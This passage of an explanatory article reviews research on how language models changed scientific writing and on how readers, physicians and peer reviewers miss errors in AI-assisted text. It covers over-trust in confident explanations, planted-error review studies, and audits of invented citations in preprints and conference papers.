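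After authors began using models, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who had not. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. One would expect this pattern if models mainly reduce the effort of writing in English.

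Kusumegi and colleagues then measured how complex the writing was, using a standard formula that counts long sentences and words with many syllables. As a rough measure of quality, they recorded whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. These scores are a useful check because some of the preprints had had only a few months to get published.

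The paper concludes that complex machine-written language often disguises weak work. That is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Weaker authors may leave more of the writing to a model. Reviewers may also recognise a model's style and mark it down, even when the research is good. If the language did disguise weak work, it didn't completely fool the ICLR reviewers, who gave those papers lower scores. It may instead mislead people who only skim the abstract.

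The output figures may also overstate how much models help, because authors might start using one just when they have several papers to finish. The detection method uses only abstracts and probably misses authors who edit a model's text heavily. The models were also much weaker than current ones, so both the gains in output and the reversal may be different today.

Scientific writing has changed well beyond these three servers. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The change was larger among authors working in countries where English is not the native language. Outsiders notice difficult words before any other part of expert style, and those words are now a weaker sign of the author's expertise than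 they were.

### Where a model is harder to catch, and where it is easier

Human bluffers have to work at each bluff. Bohannon spent ten months on his hoax, and his program could only produce the same argument with different nouns. Today a model could write 304 papers in a few hours, each with different arguments, data and flaws, so an editor couldn't expose them by comparing two submissions.

Bluffers also misuse technical terms, or stay vague where a specialist would give a number. Models seldom do either. They tend to fill a gap with something specific, which hides the gap from a casual reader but gives a careful one something to look up. Dr. Fox's contradictions and irrelevant references could have been hard to refute in a discussion, but a reader needs only a few minutes to rule out an invented article with named authors, a journal and a year. A cautious human fraud would probably avoid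 making up anything so easy to search for.

A person who is bluffing may hesitate, change the subject or get annoyed when asked follow-up questions, while a model can answer the tenth as smoothly as the first. But people remember what they said and try to keep their story consistent. A model usually has no record of its last answer when it starts a new conversation, so anyone can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which showed that it was guessing. Repeating the question fails when a model has learned a wrong answer firmly enough to give it each time, and it helps only people who can question the model. Someone with a finished manuscript can question its author instead, and an author who hasn't read the paper closely will struggle to explain why it uses a particular method.

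Tenney's witnesses lost credibility because the jurors knew who had made the mistake. A model's errors reach readers under thousands of names. If one article turns out to contain invented citations, its author may suffer, but readers have no reason to distrust the next article, even when the same model wrote it. Developers have reputations to protect, and public rankings that penalise wrong answers put some pressure on them to improve a model's average quality, but this does little to warn the reader of a particular text.

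Quality also varies differently within a text. People who misspell names and muddle references tend to be careless in their analysis too, so those mistakes are a reason to check the analysis more closely. A model's spelling and formatting are nearly always good, whether or not its analysis is. Models also do worse on rare facts, so a correct introduction to a familiar subject is weak evidence that the obscure claims after it are correct, and an expert article is usually written to make those obscure claims.

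Finally, a model can repeat the same error across many texts, while people who bluff independently usually make different mistakes. Readers therefore take agreement between several authors as evidence. If three authors each have a 10% chance of making a particular error and work independently, the chance that all three make it is 0.1%. If all three rely on one model that has learned the error, the chance could be as high as 10%, and a reader who compares their articles will find that they agree. Guesses like DeepSeek-V3's birthdays are less likely to create this false agreement because they differ from one attempt to the next. Shared errors can also help checkers, because someone who finds a mistake in one article can search for it in all the others.

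## Why do readers miss the errors?

Readers miss some errors because they don't know the subject, and others because something in the text makes them less likely to look for them. Researchers try to separate these causes by changing one feature of a text at a time, such as its tone or length. Most of their experiments use short chatbot answers, which are easier to control than whole articles.

### Fluency, confidence and length

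Fluency is hard to test separately because nearly everything a language model writes is fluent. Academics scored chatbot answers for Oliveira and colleagues over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. They had no clumsily written answers for comparison, so the study can't show how much of this was due to fluency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes doctors defer to a model more readily, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

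The evidence on confident wording is better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's answers and estimate the chance that each was right. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, which readers did not see. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models gave the right one a higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

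In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their real confidence. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. They also trusted long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), but the long explanations didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

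Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, and readers' estimates were more accurate in these cases. Readers can therefore use hedges well when the hedges carry information. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, however, because readers can know that a model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer.

Confident wording can also make readers less likely to notice a fault. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a moral situation with a picture, along with a model's verdict and reasoning. They varied the tone with words such as "possibly" or "definitely". When the reasoning was hedged, 50.4% of readers reported an error, compared with 40.5% when it was confident. These averages seem to include reasoning without errors, so part of the difference may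 come from fewer false alarms when the tone was confident. Readers did not say they trusted the confident versions more, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

### Faults that readers overlook

Park and colleagues had put one of three faults into most of the explanations. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the self-contradictory explanations and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those missing a necessary step. Even when there was no fault, 15.5% reported one. A missing step, like an omitted caveat, gives readers no text to question. Some readers may also have noticed the gap but thought the step too obvious to need stating.

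On a scale from 1 to 7, readers who missed an error rated their trust in the model at 3.12 on average, almost as high as the 3.23 from people who read reasoning without errors. Those who spotted the error gave it 1.99. Spotting the error may not have caused the distrust, because people who disliked the verdict may have read the reasoning more critically. Either way, a reader's trust is poor evidence that a text is sound, especially when something is missing. Missing steps were also the most common kind of error in explanations that six models wrote without any planted faults, though GPT-5.2, one of the six, did most of the counting.

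### Explanations for wrong answers

An explanation could help readers notice a wrong answer by giving them more to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this on 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people answered correctly in each case.

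| What came with Theta's answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to adopt Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, people rated explanations for wrong answers as justifying them just as well as explanations for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Sources helped in both cases. People with only sources were right 52.6% of the time and people with only an explanation 47.7%, averaged across the two columns.

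These scores are low because Kim and colleagues chose hard questions. They wanted people to need Theta's help, so they kept only the 12 questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Most people's first guess was therefore wrong, and because each question had only two possible answers, Theta's errors often confirmed that guess. People would probably catch more errors on questions where their intuition was better.

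Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil at about 213 million people and the continent at about 430 million, roughly half. Most people accepted the wrong answer even when the same paragraph contained the numbers that refuted it. They accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped people reject wrong answers, but the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved.

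Asking the model for more detail may not help either. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people could question ChatGPT as much as they liked. Its first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and people eventually agreed with it in nine. They then repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 tasks, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in only eight.

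A plausible explanation can also make a false claim more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Belief in a false news headline rose by 0.71 points when the AI called it true, and by another 0.32 points when the AI also gave a reason. The reasons came from GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, though the researchers had selected its best attempts.

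Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the difference may arise because someone who already thinks a true headline is true can't move much further towards the truth. Explanations whose reasons did not support their conclusion were less convincing for false headlines, so at least some readers were following the logic.

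The paper contains a plausible error. One of its examples marks the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. The researchers report that each of them checked the items independently. The mistake is in a separate set of trivia questions and does not affect the results for headlines.

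### Showing the case against an answer

Readers may do better if they also see reasons to doubt an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation. The researchers define false trust as the share of the answers people accepted that were actually wrong:

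false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
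| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Right and wrong answers were equally common, so false trust in the first row is 54.2 ÷ (54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. People who saw arguments for and against had the lowest false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues' figures show that people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about as many wrong ones. This contradicts the paper's claim that one-sided arguments and the model's reasoning increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone.

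Seeing both sides may help readers, but the groups were too small to be sure. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is only about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance.

### Sources that few people open

Citations can reassure readers who never check them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

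In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and only 45 did so on all four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes, against 1.08).

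Checking 60 references in an article takes far more work than checking three links in a short answer. If most people skip the three links even when answering questions is their only task, probably very few readers of an article open more than a handful of its references. A long reference list can therefore make a text more persuasive without making readers more likely to catch its errors.

### Time pressure and ordinary reading

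Readers with less time should check less, but the evidence for this is indirect because none of these experiments gave some readers more time than others. Clicking a source took people longer and was associated with more correct answers. But Park and colleagues found that detection rates stayed about the same when they left out the fastest responses, so rushing doesn't explain most of the errors their readers missed. The registration of a trial with doctors, published by MedPath, lists time constraints and fatigue among the factors that may make people accept a model's advice uncritically. The trial gave all its doctors the same time limit, so it couldn't measure the effect of time constraints.

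People also read differently outside an experiment, and may catch fewer errors or more as a result. Park and colleagues asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Ordinary readers rarely get that prompt, so they may notice even less. But Kim and colleagues told people not to search the web, while ordinary readers can search, ask a colleague or wait a day before deciding. They may also care more about the answer than someone earning a few dollars for a set of questions.

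Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong. If only 10% had been wrong and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the study, false trust in the group that saw only answers would have been about 9% instead of 47%. A reader who mostly uses a good model will therefore be misled less often than these experiments suggest. But people may check less after seeing a model be right many times, and then they will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

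### Does expertise protect readers?

Some errors are visible only to experts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), specialists tested a model on questions from their own fields. One noticed that an answer made no sense because it described two states that could not occur together. The specialists also designed questions to probe particular abilities, and were willing to revise their first judgments. But they were looking for faults, while experts who use a model at work are usually trying to get something else done.

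Readers who feel knowledgeable about a topic are not necessarily experts in it. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe false headlines that came with a deceptive explanation. Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. Those who said they knew the answer judged the model's answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw it alone, but 61.5% when they also saw arguments for and against it. For people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, seeing the arguments raised accuracy from 47.4% to 64.0%. These subgroups are even smaller than the original groups of 25, but a good counterargument plausibly helps people who are unsure and sometimes misleads people who were right.

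Doctors miss errors even in routine work within their own specialty. In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to edit AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of these, and only one physician addressed all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. This was a small simulation, and a physician who noticed an error but left it in would have counted as missing it, though the patient would still have received the error.

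Training in AI did not fully protect doctors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT.

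Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice the average effect. But the trial had no group of doctors working without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did measure accuracy without AI, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below that baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education.

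The clearest evidence on the effect of experience comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced radiologists on many mammograms. The suggestions were categories without any prose, so experts can defer to a machine even when there is no fluent writing to persuade them.

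Experts working just outside their specialty may be more likely to miss errors than those working within it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists in these blood diseases. Much of that benefit disappeared when the model's output was biased, so the less experienced physicians depended most on the model being right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check.

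A heart specialist reading about a rare blood disease knows the vocabulary and can follow the argument easily, but may not know the one fact that makes it wrong. None of these studies gave the same faulty prose to specialists and to experts from a neighbouring field, so the size of this risk is unknown. The risk matters for peer review because journals often have to send a paper to someone whose expertise covers only part of it.

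General warnings about AI may help less than warnings about particular claims. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who were taught which kinds of question a model tended to get wrong became better at predicting its errors, but did not answer more questions correctly when working with it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific warning on 72 doctors with AI training. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true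 benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The ratings were averages from three other language models, so this kind of warning can only flag errors that those models don't share.

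## How much gets past moderators, editors and peer reviewers?

Peer reviewers missed most of the serious errors in test manuscripts well before language models existed. Researchers measured this in planted-error studies by inserting known errors into a paper, sending it to a journal's own reviewers and counting the errors their reports mentioned. They can't count missed errors this way in ordinary publishing, because they don't know how many errors each paper contains. Invented citations are a partial exception, since a cited work either exists or doesn't, and several groups have now searched for them in very large numbers of papers.

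### Errors planted to test reviewers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a general medical journal, and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal was about to publish. The 221 reviewers who returned a report commented on two of them on average. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no difference.

In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of the Annals of Emergency Medicine. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors. Sixty-eight percent missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

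In the largest of these studies, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 BMJ reviewers each received three papers over several months, every one with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the total. They were best at spotting biased assignment of trial participants to groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned this, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

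The trial also tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package and a third got nothing. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that the trained groups found 2.96 and 3.14 major errors in the second paper, against 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. A 2016 systematic review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled four trials of training, feedback and mentoring and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though the results varied widely.

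These studies probably somewhat understate how well reviewers perform. A reviewer who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to look for the other six. In the untrained group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, so most reached the right verdict without finding most of the errors. The reviewers were also unpaid, knew the papers were part of a study, and spent a little under two hours on average, about half the usual time for a review.

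But most flawed manuscripts contain fewer than nine major errors. If a paper has only one, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it, the reviewer will probably miss it. Three reviewers working independently would catch it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is likely to be lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. All three studies are also more than 20 years old and come from medicine, so the percentages may not carry over to other fields. Researchers now run the same kind of test on AI reviewers.

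### Counting invented citations in 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the widest search for invented citations, covering about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. It includes preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and a one-in-ten sample of recent papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

They first extracted the references from the authors' source files where possible, and otherwise from PDFs or records that the platforms supplied. They then searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1% of references.

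Most of the unmatched 4.9% were not invented. Some were web pages or other non-academic sources, and the software had garbled the titles of others. Zhao and colleagues used a small language model to remove the non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. They then extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which cut the share to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the rest on Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a matching record or several papers that cited the same title.

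Even then, some of the unmatched references were genuine works that the databases don't list. The unmatched share had stayed roughly level until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the normal rate of failed matches and counted only the excess as invented. If 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now, for example, the estimate would be 0.4%, or 40 invented citations in every 10,000 references. The method can't show which 40 of the 140 unmatched references are invented.

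Subtracting a baseline removes errors that stay constant over time, but not errors that grow. If authors have started citing more genuine works that the databases don't cover, the method will count some of these as invented. The Google Scholar step leads to an undercount, because it accepts an invented reference once several papers have repeated it.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of citations on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN were invented. Zhao and colleagues put the 2025 total at 146,932 invented citations across the four collections, assuming that the trend continued through the last four months of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August count came from PubMed Central, where they had checked only a sample.

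Language models are very probably the main cause of the rise in invented citations, which began in 2023 after almost three level years and steepened in mid-2024. Research areas on arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented citations (a correlation of 0.441). Researchers who cited nonexistent works tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, senior authors on these papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers, and they may have known the literature less well.

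The invented citations are spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in wholly fabricated manuscripts from a few authors. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This makes invented citations harder for reviewers to notice, since one false reference among 50 real ones looks like the rest.

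### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, invented references made up 2.2% of all references in these manuscripts, several times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of all invented references still got through. Moderators don't normally check reference lists, so they probably stopped the remaining fifth mostly because those manuscripts had other faults.

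Journals had another chance to catch the invented citations. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and 85.3% of the invented citations were still there. This figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, perhaps partly because of their references. Some of the unmatched references may also be to genuine works missing from the databases, which authors had no reason to remove. Both problems could make journals look worse than they are, but such a high figure would still be unlikely if journals routinely checked references.

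A journal's high impact is only a limited safeguard against invented citations. The tenth of biomedical journals with the highest impact had clearly fewer, and the lowest tenth had clearly more. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers in several fields, 30 of whom answered as reviewers. Of these, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. The sample is tiny, but the answers fit the results from bioRxiv.

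Some reviewers do notice nonexistent references. The chairs of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for research on language technology, state that reviewers found many and that the organisers rejected those submissions. A final check of the accepted papers then found more than 100 with nonexistent references. Software flagged suspected cases, and senior organisers confirmed each by hand before rejecting the papers. The chairs give no count of what reviewers caught, so we can't calculate from their statement what share got past review.

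### Why the counts differ so much

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in The Lancet, gives a far lower rate for the same archive of biomedical papers. It defines a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), which compares the two audits, reports that the Lancet team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

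Some of the gap comes from whether references or papers are counted, because invented references can be a small share of all references but affect a large share of papers. If 0.4% of references were invented and spread randomly, about 18% of papers with 50 references would contain at least one invented reference.

The two results still differ by a factor of about 27 when converted to the same unit. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 1,400 invented citations per 10,000 papers. The Lancet team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, according to the librarian Aaron Tay.

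The two estimates probably differ mainly because the teams examined different sets of references. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that came with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, which left out about 28 million of the 125.6 million references in the papers they studied. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so invented citations are probably much more common among the references they left out. Practical Neurology also notes that the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed. The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues also call their estimate conservative, but it depends on the baseline staying constant, and the true number may lie between the two. The steep rise that both teams found is better established than either total.

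Audits of computer science conferences differ mainly in what they count as a false reference. Xu and colleagues searched papers from eight AI and computer security conferences for references whose titles they could not trace. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three language technology conferences, including ACL. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used the program RefChecker on four conferences, including USENIX Security and NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, published a count for NeurIPS in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education, including the 2026 SIGCSE Technical Symposium.

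| Audit | Papers | What counted as false | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Eight conferences, 2025 | Untraceable or seriously wrong title | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three conferences, 2025 | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | 2.59% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2025 | Changes typical of a language model, confirmed by a person | About 1% |
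| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | No such work, or largely wrong authors | About 5% with two or more |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE, 2026 | Fabricated details | 2.3% |

Counts of false references depend partly on whether a study includes those that attach the wrong authors to a real title. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they would count such a reference as valid, while Russinovich and colleagues would count it as false. Sakai and colleagues would probably not have flagged it, because their first filter also compared only titles. That filter was limited to references that mentioned arXiv or conferences like ACL, which lowered their count further.

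GPTZero has the broadest definition in the table, covering changes as small as expanding an author's initial into the wrong first name, yet its rate is the lowest. Its staff scanned 4,841 NeurIPS papers and report finding hundreds of false references, but they published only 100 confirmed examples, from 51 or 53 papers (the page gives both figures). The 1% is therefore a minimum. GPTZero also gains customers when false references alarm people. The page promotes its checking tool, and Fortune (2026) reports that the ICLR conference has hired the company to check submissions.

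Anyone can check the published examples, which makes them useful despite GPTZero's commercial interest. One NeurIPS paper cites a work by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another cites John Doe and Jane Smith. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. The list does include doubtful cases, though. One research team replied that an error had occurred while they were generating a reference, and they supplied the real work they had meant to cite.

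False references also have causes other than AI. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, a period that starts well before ChatGPT. Sixteen papers cited a real paper, on a method called AugMix, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the error to a conference website whose "cite" button supplied that title, so the people who copied it may never have used a language model.

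### When the checker is wrong

An audit can also overstate the number of false references. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing work. A reader's question prompted him to re-examine the data. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), puts the fabrication rate at 0.14%.

The original software marked 939 citations as nonexistent, but when İlter compared them with the authors' source files, none turned out to be fabricated. The software had read the references from PDF files, and in doing so it dropped spaces, treated fragments of tables as references, and captured extra text after each DOI, so that correct identifiers stopped working.

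He then checked 9,012 scholarly references from the source files and found 13 fabrications. Nine were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing. The original audit had therefore raised hundreds of false alarms and missed the real cases.

Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real works into one that doesn't exist. One cites the paper on Self-Refine, a method for improving a model's answers, with its correct arXiv number but invented authors and extra words in the title. A program that only checks whether the arXiv number exists would accept it. Automatic comparison of author names flagged just two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

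Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe a thin spread. Fifty papers are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

Ready-made tools also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 with problems, ranging from a wrong venue to a work that nobody could trace. The recall and precision in the table are calculated from their counts.

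| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

Nearly a third of the references in this test had problems. At the same false-alarm rate, RefChecker would raise about 20 false alarms in an ordinary manuscript with 40 sound references. The results depend heavily on how a team uses the tool. Russinovich and colleagues report that reference-level rates were usually below 1% with RefChecker, presumably because they ignored small errors such as a wrong year and searched the web again for anything unresolved.

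A paper with several flagged references is much more likely to cite a nonexistent work than a paper with only one. Sakai and colleagues checked every paper with at least one flagged reference and found that 5% of those with one flag cited a nonexistent work, as did 61% of those with four flags and all ten with nine or more. But two thirds of the papers that cited nonexistent works had only one or two flags, so an editor who checked only heavily flagged papers would miss most of them.

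Scanning papers is cheap, but checking what the software flags takes far more work. Russinovich and colleagues spent about $0.04 per paper in one scan of a whole conference. At that rate, scanning all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would cost less than $900. When Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 citations, 16 people spent about a month checking them and found that more than two thirds were valid.

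### Does a false reference mean that the findings are wrong?

If a published paper cites a work that doesn't exist, its authors, reviewers and editors either didn't look the work up or did nothing about what they found. Given how reviewers describe their habits, the first is far more likely. But a nonexistent reference doesn't show that the paper's findings are wrong. A machine learning paper might cite an invented article in its survey of earlier work and still report a sound experiment. None of these audits tested whether the affected papers' results were correct.

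The audits count all false references equally, but how much one matters depends on what the paper uses it for. If a review recommends a drug dose because of a trial that never took place, removing the reference removes the evidence for the dose, whereas nothing changes if the invented work was only the fifth example of a well-known technique.

A false reference is still a reason to read the rest of a paper more carefully. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected and papers in the lowest-impact journals had more false references. In İlter's sample, one of the two papers with the most fabrications also had the most wrong identifiers, and the other had the most references that only partly matched a real work. These patterns suggest that carelessness with references often accompanies other carelessness. They don't hold for every paper, though, and Russinovich and colleagues found likely invented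 citations even in award-winning papers.

Reviewers mostly don't check references and spend their time on methods and novelty, so how many invented citations get past them tells us very little about how well they judge an experiment. The planted-error studies measure that more directly. In those studies, reviewers found roughly a quarter to a third of the serious faults.

The absence of invented references is weak evidence that a paper is reliable. An author can use a free tool to find the false references, replace them with real ones and leave the argument unchanged. The new references may not support the sentences that cite them, and a search for nonexistent titles can't detect this. As more authors and conferences use such tools, counts of invented citations may fall without the papers becoming any more reliable.

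### Results marked as placeholders

Some manuscripts contain statements that their own results are not real, a more direct sign that nobody read them closely. In October 2026 the computer scientist Nihar Shah searched arXiv papers and ICLR 2027 submissions for such statements. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR submissions and more than a dozen arXiv papers that he confirmed by hand. In one submission, a note with the tables begins "All values are simulated placeholder results", followed by a request to replace them with actual experimental outputs.

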